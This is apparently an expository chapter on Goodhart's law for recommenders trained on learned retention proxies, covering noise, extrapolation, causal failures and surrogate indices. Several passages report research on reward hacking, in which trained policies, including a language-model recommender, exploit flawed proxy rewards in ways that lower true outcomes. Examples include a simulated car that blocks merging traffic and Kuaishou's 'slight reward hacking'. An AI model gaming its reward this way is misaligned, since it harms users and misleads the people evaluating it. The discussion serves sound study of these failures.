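A predictor is *calibrated* if, among cases with a given prediction, the true values average out to that prediction. Unbiasedness is the reverse condition, that among cases with a given true value, the predictions average out to that value. In the running example, dividing every score by five makes the predictor calibrated. The same title still wins out of the 100, but its predicted gain is now 1.1 points, which matches its actual gain. The scores are no longer unbiased, since a title with a true effect of 2 points now scores 0.4 on average.

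Least squares produces a calibrated predictor if the model has the right form and unlimited data. If the cases with the highest predictions are then selected from the distribution used for fitting, their average outcome will match their average prediction. So a perfectly calibrated predictor of retention under the old policy would avoid the optimizer's curse on that policy's distribution, even though it would still be wrong about most individual members.

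The curse returns because a service has to estimate its predictor from a finite log. A reader commenting on the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) thought the curse contradicted a basic rule about averages of averages, until they noticed that the decision-maker only estimates the payoffs from a sample. Chance errors in that sample help decide which option wins, so a different sample could have produced a different winner.

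How much this matters depends on how much data the service has for each quantity it estimates. Three weights fitted to data from millions of members will have tiny chance errors, but a network that in effect learns a separate value for each of 50,000 titles will have large errors for titles that few people watched. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) warn in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that optimization can exploit a model's prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data, and that policies tailored to detailed individual characteristics make this much worse. Such a policy chooses the option with the highest prediction separately for each kind of member, so it has many more chances to select an error.

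The service's earlier check, in which about 80% of members with a score of 0.8 stayed, does not rule this out, because it tested members' scores, whereas training maximizes the credit for individual recommendations. The service could choose a policy on one half of its data and evaluate it on the other. That would remove the chance overestimate from the evaluation but, as Bastani and colleagues point out, it would not find a better policy if the chosen one were ineffective.

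### Shrinking the estimates

Companies run into the same problem when they launch whatever did best in an A/B test, where it goes by the name of the winner's curse. The usual reply is *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate toward a typical value before anyone uses it. Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, describes the version Amazon applied to its tests. If past experience suggests that true effects have mean $\mu$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(v)$, the adjusted estimate is

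$$\tilde v = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,(u - \mu),$$

which is the noise formula again, with an average that need not be zero. Across the features that met the launch criteria at Amazon in 2023, the adjusted total effect on an engagement measure was 41% of the unadjusted total.

If every estimate has the same error variance, shrinkage multiplies them all by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The service would pick the same title and get the same 1.1 points, but its forecast would be more accurate. A larger gain would require better data. With four times as many viewers per title, the standard deviation of the errors would fall from 2 points to 1, and picking the title with the highest estimate out of 100 would gain about 1.8 points.

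Unequal errors are a different matter. Take true effects with mean 0 and variance 1, a niche film with a predicted effect of +5 points and an error variance of 9, and a popular film with a predicted effect of +3 and an error variance of 1:

$$5 \times \frac{1}{1+9} = 0.5, \qquad 3 \times \frac{1}{1+1} = 1.5.$$

The ranking reverses. Error variances like these would come from about 180 viewers for the niche film and 1,600 for the popular one. A policy that maximizes the raw score will drift toward titles with little data, because their scores have the largest errors. Shrinkage counteracts this drift. It also changed Amazon's rankings, moving one product group from slightly behind three others to ahead of all three.

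Amazon's 41% depends on the assumed distribution of true effects, and Kessler had no second measurement to check it against. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) used second measurements from 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The unadjusted estimates differed from the repeat results by an average of 0.128 percentage points. Shrinkage based on one normal distribution for all experiments reduced this to 0.112, and a version that shrinks very large estimates less reduced it to 0.101. The repeat results are also noisy, so none of the methods could have reached zero.

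The second version did better because some of the large effects were real. When true effects are occasionally much larger than a normal distribution would allow, shrinkage that assumes a normal distribution reduces them as if they were noise, and in some of Mudd and colleagues' simulations it did worse than no adjustment. They also show that if the assumed distribution is right and each experiment tests a different change, shrinkage needs no further correction for launching only the winners. A further correction is necessary if a company tests one new recommender repeatedly and counts only the tests it passed.

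Applying this to a recommender requires an error variance for each recommendation. Neural networks do not ordinarily provide one, but ensembles and other pessimistic methods, covered later, are attempts to approximate it.

### When a few errors are very large

So far the errors have been normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 999 titles in 1,000, and a logging fault makes the remaining one too high by between 20 and 98 points. The error variance is still about 4, so the score's correlation with the true effect is still 0.45, but the results of selection are very different.

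| Titles compared | Actual gain, normal errors (points) | Actual gain, rare large errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.1 |

A list of 100 titles probably contains no faulty score, so the service picks the truly best title. A list of 10,000 contains about ten faulty scores, and the service picks the title with the largest error almost regardless of its true effect on retention.

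Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. The faulty scores resemble such a distribution over the range in the table. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whose analysis centres on tails, assume that the error is independent of the goal, keep only the top fraction of candidates by proxy score, and examine how the goal changes as that fraction shrinks. They find that whether the effect is weak, making further optimization useless, or strong, making it harmful, depends on which distribution has the heavier tail.

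| Goal and error | Average goal among the selected | Correlation of proxy and goal among the selected |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Falls to zero very slowly |
| Bounded goal, exponential error | Levels off | Zero past a certain point (weak) |
| Bounded goal, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the overall average | Becomes negative, then approaches zero (strong) |
| Both power-law, goal with the heavier tail | Keeps rising | Approaches one |

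In the third case, the goal has an upper bound, so beyond a certain score any further increase has to come from error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, one should keep about the top half of the candidates, and keeping only the top 1% would require 0.99995. This limit would rule out nearly all use of retention proxies, but they derived it for power-law errors. With normal errors and a correlation of only 0.45, choosing the single best of 10,000 titles still helped.

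As long as errors are independent of true effects, a larger true effect can only improve a title's chance of being selected. The selected title's expected effect therefore can't be lower than that of a title picked at random, however heavy the tail. Over-optimization can still be harmful in the sense of losing everything that milder selection had gained, but it can push the expected result below the average candidate only if errors depend on true effects.

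### Errors that go with bad outcomes

If the titles with faulty scores in the example also reduce retention by 3 points on average, the top-scoring title of 10,000 will reduce it by about 3 points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such losses have no general limit. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then makes the expected value of the goal fall indefinitely.

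Their simulated recommender shows errors of this more systematic kind. In each round it recommends an item, represented by a number, and the user says whether they would have preferred a higher or lower one. The user has a fixed underlying preference, but what they ask for drifts toward what they have already seen. Each candidate algorithm adjusts its recommendations by a different step size. The proxy is the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, estimated as if habits formed more slowly than they do.

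Across 100,000 candidates, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The candidate with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. The setup favours a large gap because satisfaction rises extremely steeply as a recommendation approaches exactly what the user wants, so a few near-perfect matches dominate the totals. The error also comes from a wrong assumption about users, and collecting more data under that assumption would not remove it.

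El-Mhamdi returned to the question with a new co-author. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When the true effect and the error are jointly normal with covariance $c$, the slope in the noise formula becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(e) + 2c}.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the true effect and the score, which is positive whenever the two were positively correlated before selection. Under joint normality, selecting on such a score therefore still helps on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign* because the goal keeps improving while the correlation among the selected candidates falls to zero.

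Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. The expected goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a *lighter* tail, so the heaviness of the tail alone does not determine the damage. They use "strong" only for this fall to the minimum, so the bounded goal with power-law errors, which the 2024 paper called strong, counts as weak in theirs.

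### Whether staying close to the old policy helps

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether keeping the new policy close to the old one avoids the extreme errors depends on how one measures closeness. They study the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a case's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's cases.

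Suppose that under the old policy one case in a million has a score 1,000 points above average purely through error. A new policy that produces such cases 0.5% of the time raises the average score by 5 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.04. If the tail is heavy enough that one case in a hundred million has an error of 10,000 points, producing those cases 0.05% of the time raises the average by the same 5 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.005. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while performance on the true goal stays about the same. The chi-squared divergence behind the floors in the previous section is about 25 in both cases, so a limit on it would have caught the change.

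Their other results concern selection by a threshold, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang. If the error is independent of the true effect and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true effect eventually falls back to its original average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true effects have no upper limit, the expected true effect grows without limit. The second result extends a consequence of the noise formula, which Gao and colleagues had used to interpret their language-model experiments.

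### Which of these results apply to retention

None of these papers measures how a retention proxy's errors are distributed, so a service has to infer this from how it computes its own proxy. A retention rate averaged over several hundred members has nearly normal errors, because each member contributes only a 0 or a 1. If the errors come mainly from chance in which members stayed, they are also nearly independent of the true effects, and the noise formula is a good approximation. In that case, the policy will gain less than predicted, and shrinkage will correct the forecast.

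The $\pi/\beta$ weights described earlier can undo this. If the old policy showed a title once in 100,000 recommendations and the new one shows it once in 10, the weight is 10,000, so one member who happened to stay can outweigh thousands of others. Bastani and colleagues recommend staying closer to the policy that collected the data because large weights make the evaluation unreliable.

A linear score such as the streaming service's can go well above 1, the maximum for a probability, when a member has extreme viewing hours. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result, so capping the score at 1 is an easy precaution. Capping does not make the score more accurate, and once many titles reach the cap, the score can't be used to rank them.

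Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because many errors come from what the score leaves out. The very long series in the earlier example added viewing hours but led members to cancel when it ended. Those cancellations made its true effect negative, and the score was too high because it left them out. A larger sample of viewers would only have given a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity.

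## Extremal Goodhart, when the policy leaves the range the proxy was fitted on

Extremal Goodhart, as in the earlier example of members who watch twelve hours a day, can occur without the noise described in the previous section. A score can have almost no error on any behaviour in the log and still be badly wrong for behaviour the log does not contain.

### A straight line fitted to part of a curve

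Suppose a member's chance of staying depends only on $h$, the average number of hours they watch per day:

$$f(h) = 0.50 + 0.10h - 0.02h^2.$$

More viewing helps up to 2.5 hours a day, where retention peaks at 62.5%, and hurts after that. Under the old policy, members watch between 0.5 and 1.5 hours, spread evenly over that range. The streaming service fits a straight line to plenty of data and gets

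$$\hat y = 0.518 + 0.06h.$$

| Daily hours | Predicted retention | Actual retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| 1.0 | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.8% | 60.5% |
| 2.5 | 66.8% | 62.5% |
| 4.0 | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| 5.0 | 81.8% | 50.0% |

Within the old range, the line is off by at most about a third of a percentage point. But a policy trained to raise the score will increase viewing as far as it can, because each extra hour adds six points to the score. At 4 hours a day, retention is no higher than it was at 1 hour. At 5 hours, it is almost 8 points below the old policy's average, while the score has risen by 24 points.

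The example assumes that an hour of viewing has the same effect whatever led the member to watch it. The section on causal Goodhart drops that assumption.

### A model that is too simple, or a world that changes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into *model insufficiency* and *change in regime*. In model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the fitted model simplifies it in a way that makes little difference in the observed range. Their example is a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms are small. The straight line above has this problem, since the squared term it omits hardly matters between 0.5 and 1.5 hours but dominates at 5 hours.

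In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes past some point, so even a model that is exactly right throughout the observed range will fail beyond that point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that the relationship between wind speed and height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. For the streaming service, retention might follow the straight line exactly up to 2 hours a day and then drop, because at that rate members run out of titles they want to see.

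The measurement can also become inaccurate at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, if autoplay keeps running after people fall asleep, the viewing hours logged beyond some point are mostly time spent asleep.

### Why held-out members do not reveal the problem

The service sets aside 10,000 members from the old policy and sorts them by hours watched into four bands of 2,500. The standard error of the retention rate in each band is about 1 percentage point, three times the line's largest error in the old range, so the line passes the check.

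The service could fit a curve instead. With 10,000 members, however, the estimated coefficient on $h^2$ has a standard error of 0.066, more than three times the coefficient's true size of 0.02. The curve's forecast for 4 hours a day then has a 95% margin of error of about 116 percentage points, so a precise but wrong forecast has been replaced by a very imprecise one. Whenever sampling error bends the fitted curve upwards, a policy that maximizes the forecast will move towards 4 hours.

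In the change-of-regime version, the held-out data contain no evidence of the problem. Members who watch 0.5 to 1.5 hours have the same retention rates whether retention keeps rising after 2 hours or collapses, so any test computed from their records gives the same result in both cases. The guarantee based on the old correlation also no longer applies, because the old policy had zero probability of producing a four-hour day.

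### Stronger models and longer plans

A score that is safe with a weak recommender can be harmful with a strong one. If the recommender can only raise viewing to 2.5 hours a day, retention rises from 58% to 62.5%, which is less than the line predicted but still a gain. If a stronger recommender raises viewing to 5 hours, retention falls to 50%. The stronger recommender causes this drop just by increasing viewing more, without having to search for the score's weak points as it would in adversarial Goodhart.

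Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this pattern in simulations that included the highway merge described earlier. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments and varied the size of the networks they trained by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as optimization became more powerful, suddenly in four of those cases. On the highway, small networks slowed the other traffic slightly to let the car merge, and only larger ones learned to stop the merging car on the ramp.

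In most cases, the proxy and true rewards remained positively correlated even under the policies that did harm. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic controller finer control over acceleration, true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant, so monitoring the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline. The researchers chose the proxies for their flaws, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often a learned retention score would fail. But the sudden falls in true reward are a reason not to assume that a score that worked for one generation of recommender will work for the next.

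Planning further ahead also widens the range of behaviour a policy can produce. Suppose the first episode of a long series draws fewer hours tonight than a popular film, but often starts a habit of four hours a night. A policy trained only on tonight's credit will recommend the film, while one trained on a month's total credit will recommend the series, because it counts the later hours at the line's inflated rate. Shortening the horizon would avoid this, but it would also miss the slow-building effects that companies adopted retention proxies to capture.

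### Offline gains that disappeared at Netflix

Netflix met a version of this problem when it adopted deep learning for an earlier generation of recommenders (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021, *Deep learning for recommender systems*). Some of its deep models did much better than older methods on held-out historical data. In one case, giving a model the exact time of each viewing, rather than time divided into blocks, improved its offline ranking measure by more than 30 percentage points. But when Netflix A/B tested deep models with large offline gains, the gains sometimes disappeared, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one.

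Steck and colleagues attribute this partly to Netflix training its models on short-term behaviour, such as clicks and plays, as a proxy for long-term satisfaction. They suspect that the connection between the two can break down in certain ranges or under extrapolation. A simple model may never reach the point where it breaks down. They write that a deep model given the wrong problem will solve it more accurately than a weaker model would.

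They also point to differences between the training data and the people the model goes on to serve. The model that used exact times is a literal case of extrapolation, because in production it always received the current time, which was later than anything in its training data. Netflix retrained such models regularly so that they never had to extrapolate far.

The article does not report how many tests went wrong or by how much. It also attributes the mismatch in general to correlation not indicating causation, so extremal Goodhart is only part of its explanation. Netflix eventually got large improvements from deep learning in live tests, after revising both its offline measures and its models.

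OneRec, a newer recommender at the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, shows a similar gap. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training it on a predicted view-through rate. When the model learned from recommendations it generated itself during training, rather than from those of a fixed earlier version, the predicted reward rose by a further 5.61%. Time spent in the app rose by only a further 0.04%, below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant. The Kuaishou team blames a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking". That may be right, but regressional Goodhart would also produce a large predicted gain with a small actual one.

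Some failures that look like over-optimization have other causes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a small language model to recommend Amazon products, using the scores of a fixed conventional recommender as the reward. On beauty products, in one setup, the number of different products the model ranked first across 15,750 test users fell from 1,317 to 837. When the conventional recommender ranked the catalogue itself, it put 3,407 different products first. A policy that fully maximized the score would have made the same choices, so the narrowing can't have come from over-optimizing the score. Li and colleagues traced it partly to each product's average score across all users. When they subtracted that average from the reward, the count rose to 1,830.

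### Why true reward can rise and then fall

In the watch-hours example, retention starts to fall because the true curve bends. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that true reward can rise and then fall even without such a bend.

They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, the frequencies of situations and actions. These frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with how situations follow one another, so the possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Both the proxy and the true reward are linear in the frequencies, so each corresponds to a direction across the polytope.

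Training moves the policy in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, that is the proxy's own direction. If it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true reward's direction, the true reward must also rise. When the policy reaches a side, some frequency has hit zero and can't fall further. Training then continues along the side in the direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

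Suppose a service shows only series, films and short clips, always in the same situation. The proxy gives them credits of 3, 2 and 0, while their true values are 1, 3 and 0. The angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees, so their correlation is 0.5 under a policy that shows all three equally often.

| Stage of training | Series | Films | Clips | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
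| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| No clips left | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Proxy maximized | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, training replaces clips with series and films, and either replacement improves the service. Once no clips are left, training can raise the proxy only by replacing films with series, which makes the service worse.

In a larger problem, the feasible region has many sides, and the policy can hit one after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, as it does, each unit of movement raises the proxy by no more than the last. The path turns further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in true reward more likely as optimization pressure increases. A smaller angle between the proxy and true rewards makes that fall less likely.

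The proxy overrates series by the same amount throughout this example, so the score never extrapolates. Only the set of improvements still open to the policy changes. This fits the general definition of extremal Goodhart because a relationship that held among policies near the starting point fails at the edge. The failure does not come from a lack of data about unusual behaviour or a change in how members respond.

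### How often it happened in simulation

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated networks of situations. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, called one the true reward, and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased.

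That figure depends on how the researchers drew the rewards. Their proxies blended the true reward with a random function, whereas a retention score is fitted to real outcomes and could fail much less or more often. The comparisons between experiments are more informative. Proxies at a wider angle from the true reward produced larger falls, and closer proxies tended to reach their peak later. Policies that gave more weight to future reward also had larger falls, as expected from the argument about planning, but the correlation was only 0.07.

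### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop training. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops at the first step where

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert \mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \tilde R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert \tilde R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction within the shape. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement. If it is too small, the policy is moving so nearly sideways that at least one true reward within the angle $\theta$ would fall.

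In the example with series, films and clips, the length is 2.16, and with $\theta$ set to 60 degrees the threshold is 1.87. While clips remain, the proxy gains 2.16 per unit of movement, so training continues. Once they are gone, the proxy gains only 0.71 per unit along the edge, so training stops at 60% series and 40% films, which is the best point on the path. If the service had assumed an angle of at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.56, and training would have continued until only series were left.

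The rule prevented a fall in true reward in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but the average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10% in the randomly generated environments to 44% in grids with a cliff to avoid. These losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at 2.60 instead of 3.00 would have given up 0.40 unnecessarily. Stopping early also doesn't direct training toward a better policy. A policy of films alone has a true reward of 3.00, but training on this proxy never gets near it.

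The rule also depends on knowing the angle $\theta$. If the chosen bound on $\theta$ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from resource-intensive direct evaluations of the true reward.

For a retention proxy, logs from the old policy can't determine the angle, because the angle counts every situation and action equally, however rarely that policy produced them. Two rewards can agree almost perfectly on logged members who watch 0.5 to 1.5 hours a day and still be far apart by this measure. The rule also needs the new policy's occupancy measure, which is hard to calculate without a good simulation of users.

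Direct evaluation is more promising. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that trains until the stopping condition is met, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller bound on the angle, and repeats. They prove that it ends at the truly best policy if the bound shrinks towards zero. For the streaming service, each new proxy could require another 90-day experiment.

### Would more data of the same kind help?

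More data would help with regressional Goodhart, and so would shrinkage. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning takes care of it. Neither remedy corrects the straight line outside the range it was fitted on. Unlimited data from the old policy would only make the estimate of its slope, 0.06, more precise, and shrinkage would leave the line unchanged because it is already calibrated on the old range.

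Whether the policy has left the range the proxy was fitted on is a better sign of extremal Goodhart than the size of the damage. A retention gain that later disappears doesn't rule out regressional Goodhart, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that heavy-tailed errors can also undo earlier gains.

The answer is less clear if the service changes its model. With a million members and a curve in place of the line, it would forecast about 58% retention at 4 hours a day, with a 95% margin of 12 points, which is precise enough to reject the line's 76%. But the forecast depends on the guess that a squared term describes retention all the way to 4 hours. If the relationship changes at 2 hours, the extra data will make the service more confident in a wrong forecast.

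A few extreme cases in the log would help much more. Suppose one member in 10,000 already watches 4 hours a day. A log of 100,000 members contains about ten of them, and the standard error of their retention rate is 16 percentage points. In a log of 10 million, there are about a thousand and the standard error falls to 1.6 points, so retention at 4 hours a day can be estimated directly instead of extrapolated.

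The service would still have to look at those members separately. Including them in the straight-line fit lowers its prediction for 4 hours only from 75.8% to 75.6%, because the other 9,999 in every 10,000 members outweigh them. The members who watched 4 hours also chose to do so under the old policy, so members whom a new policy pushes to 4 hours may respond differently.

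## Causal Goodhart, when the proxy tracks retention without producing it

In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy does not raise retention. For example, members who choose to watch 4 hours a day may have their own reasons to both watch and stay, so getting other members to watch as much might not retain them. Causal Goodhart can arise because something else causes both the proxy and retention, because the intention to stay raises the proxy, or because the policy also affects retention in a way the proxy does not capture.

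### A common cause

Suppose half the members of a music service have plenty of free time. They like 10 songs a month, and 90% of them stay. The other half are busy, like 2 songs a month, and stay at a rate of 50%. Free time leads people both to like songs and to stay, while a like in itself does nothing for retention. A straight line fitted to the log has a slope of

$$\frac{90 - 50}{10 - 2} = 5 \text{ points per like.}$$

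The service now enlarges the like button, and every member likes 4 more songs a month. The average score rises from 70% to 90%. Nobody has more free time than before, so retention stays at 70%.

Part of this forecast is also an extrapolation, because members with free time now like 14 songs, more than anyone in the log. But the error does not depend on that. If a different button affected only the busy members and took them from 2 likes to 10, everyone would like 10 songs, as half the members in the log did. The score would be 90% for every member, and retention would still be 70%. In the notation of causal inference,

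$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid L = 10] = 90\%, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(L = 10)] = 70\%.$$

The left side is the retention rate among members who happened to like 10 songs. The right side is what the retention rate would be if something made every member like 10 songs. A score fitted to logged data estimates the left side, but a policy trained on that score needs an estimate of the right side.

Logging more members would only confirm the slope of 5, and so would the redrawn samples that Wang and colleagues relied on. Including free time in the fit would reduce the weight on likes to zero, provided that likes varied within each half, but services rarely observe variables like free time.

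*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Participants broadly expected this bias in anything learned from logs, and gave free time as one example of a hidden cause. Those from media platforms questioned whether anyone could ever remove the bias from estimates of the link between short-term and long-term engagement. The paper cites a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many ads listeners heard. Observational estimates, some with detailed controls, often missed the long-term effect that the experiment measured, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

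### The intention to stay comes first

Some members of the music service pay for a year in advance. Because they know they will be around, they like songs and build a library. Large libraries correlate with retention in the log because the decision to stay led to the library. Persuading monthly subscribers to build libraries too does not make them commit to a year.

Staying on day 90 can't cause a like in week two. The earlier intention to stay causes both, so this is a special kind of common cause. It deserves separate treatment because many retention proxies predict well precisely when they reveal an intention. Meta's survey question about returning for similar posts measures intention directly. A policy can raise such a measure by making people more inclined to return, which is what the company wants, or by changing how readily they express an inclination they already have.

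### A path the proxy does not register

The proxy can also fail when it does cause retention. Suppose each extra like now adds 2 points of retention, because it gives the member a song to come back to. A new policy fills members' queues with recent hits, and they each like one more song a month. The policy also makes sessions sound alike, which lowers retention by 5 points without changing how many songs members like. The score rises by 2 points while retention falls by 3, because the score weights likes correctly but omits the effect of repetitive sessions.

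Bing once degraded its search results as an experiment. According to the account that Sigerson and colleagues quote, people put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence, and came back less often. Engagement measured by queries per task would have gone up.

A proxy can also miss a positive effect. A policy that filters out misleading titles may reduce clicks this week and still improve retention, because members come to trust the recommendations. A service that relied on clicks would reject that policy and might never learn that it would have improved retention.

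### Likes at Spotify

Schultzberg, a staff data scientist at Spotify, describes this problem in *When Proxy Metrics Break* (2026). Teams at Spotify look for early behaviour that signals an intention to return. For example, someone who likes a song probably means to hear it again. A team that assumes more likes mean more retention will make the like button larger, move it to a more prominent place or animate it, and likes will go up.

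Schultzberg reports seeing this in real experiments. A team raised the proxy by 20% and the experiment looked like a clear win, but when the long-term data came in, the main metric had barely moved. The post does not identify the proxy or give the number of experiments. Retention is also noisy, so a small gain can easily go unnoticed, though a gain as large as the one predicted from the logs would be harder to miss. In the imaginary music service, 20% more likes is 1.2 more likes per member, which would predict a 6-point gain in retention.

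Schultzberg thinks retention could even fall if people return to a library cluttered with songs they never much cared for. Schultzberg also warns about lifetime-value models, which resemble a learned retention proxy because they forecast a user's long-term value from early signals. If such a model weights likes heavily, a team can raise likes by 15%, see the forecast rise and declare success. Because many teams treat the model as a black box, months can pass before anyone notices that the predicted gains have not occurred.

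Schultzberg advises teams to design every change for its long-term value and to use the proxy only to check the result. On this view, likes should rise because the music got better. A person can follow that advice, but a policy trained on a proxy reward can't, because training reinforces whatever raises the proxy. Although a recommender can't change the size of the like button, it can raise likes by playing famous songs that almost everybody likes by reflex instead of lesser-known songs that the member might come to love.

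According to the post, optimizing a proxy would still work if the recommender's whole effect on retention passed through that proxy. Statisticians have spent decades working out when this condition holds.

### When a surrogate is safe

Medical researchers often judge a drug by an early sign, such as tumour size, because waiting for deaths takes years. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard under which an early outcome counts as a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

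Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, extend this idea to a situation much like the streaming service's. Let $W$ be 1 for members on the new policy and 0 for members on the old one, $S$ their early behaviour, $X$ what the service knew about them beforehand, and $Y$ whether they stay. An experiment provides $W$, $S$ and $X$, but ends before anyone knows $Y$. An older log provides $S$, $X$ and $Y$ for other members. From the log, the service estimates the *surrogate index*

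$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,],$$

which is a learned retention proxy under another name. Athey and colleagues prove that the new policy's average effect on the index equals its average effect on retention if three conditions hold:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among members with the same $X$, which policy a member gets is unrelated to how they would behave, or whether they would stay, under either policy.
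- *Surrogacy*, written $W \perp Y \mid S, X$: within the experiment, once someone knows a member's $S$ and $X$, learning which policy the member had gives no further information about whether they stay. Athey and colleagues take this condition from Prentice.
- *Comparability*: members with the same $S$ and $X$ stay at the same rate in the log and in the experiment, and the log covers every combination of $S$ and $X$ that the experiment produces.

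For a linear score, the service measures the policy's effect on each behaviour, multiplies each effect by that behaviour's weight, and adds the results.

Early outcomes can predict long-term effects well. Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme that ran at several sites in California. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its early outcomes, using the relationship between early and long-term outcomes at the other sites. With six quarters of data, their estimate was close to the effect measured over nine years. For employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results. But nobody had designed the training programme to raise the predicted outcome.

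### How a recommender breaks each condition

An A/B test is unconfounded because it assigns the new policy at random. Training on the old policy's logs lacks this protection. The old policy showed astronomy videos mainly to people who already seemed interested in astronomy, so the members who saw them differed from those who did not. The service can adjust for this if the log records everything the old policy used to make its choices, but that adjustment does not account for videos members found through searches and friends. A later A/B test fairly compares the finished policy with the old one, but it does not correct the credit that individual recommendations received during training.

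Surrogacy fails when the policy has an effect that early behaviour does not reflect, as with the monotonous queue of hits. It also fails when a hidden cause links early behaviour to retention, even if the policy has no effect on retention. The button that moves busy members from 2 likes to 10 is an example. In the control group, 90% of members with 10 likes stay, compared with 70% in the treatment group. Surrogacy requires these rates to be equal, so that knowing which button a member had does not help predict whether they will stay once their likes are known.

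Permanent changes to the recommender raise another difficulty, which Sigerson and colleagues list among the field's open problems. The recommender keeps choosing titles for 76 days after the streaming service computes its two-week score, and those later choices can't affect retention through behaviour the service has already recorded. A training course that ends before the measurements are taken doesn't have this problem.

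Comparability fails when the new policy produces the same behaviour by different means. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. When the logged advertisements are informative, people who click are often interested in the item, and many of them buy it. Clickbait attracts clicks without creating interest, so clicks no longer predict purchases as they did in the log. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error, because people misled by clickbait tend to leave quickly. This works well for advertisements written without regard to the index, but a policy trained on the index will favour items that raise both measures.

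The service can't tell from these two datasets alone that the conditions have failed. Athey and colleagues prove that the conditions jointly have no testable implications, because no member in the data has both a known policy and a known long-term outcome. They also show that when surrogacy and comparability fail, the calculation measures the policy's causal effect on the index. For the bigger button, that effect is a 20-point rise in the average score. Sigerson and colleagues note that estimates based on a surrogate index often have much narrower confidence intervals than direct estimates of the long-term effect, and that these intervals leave out the bias from hidden causes.

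### The surrogate paradox

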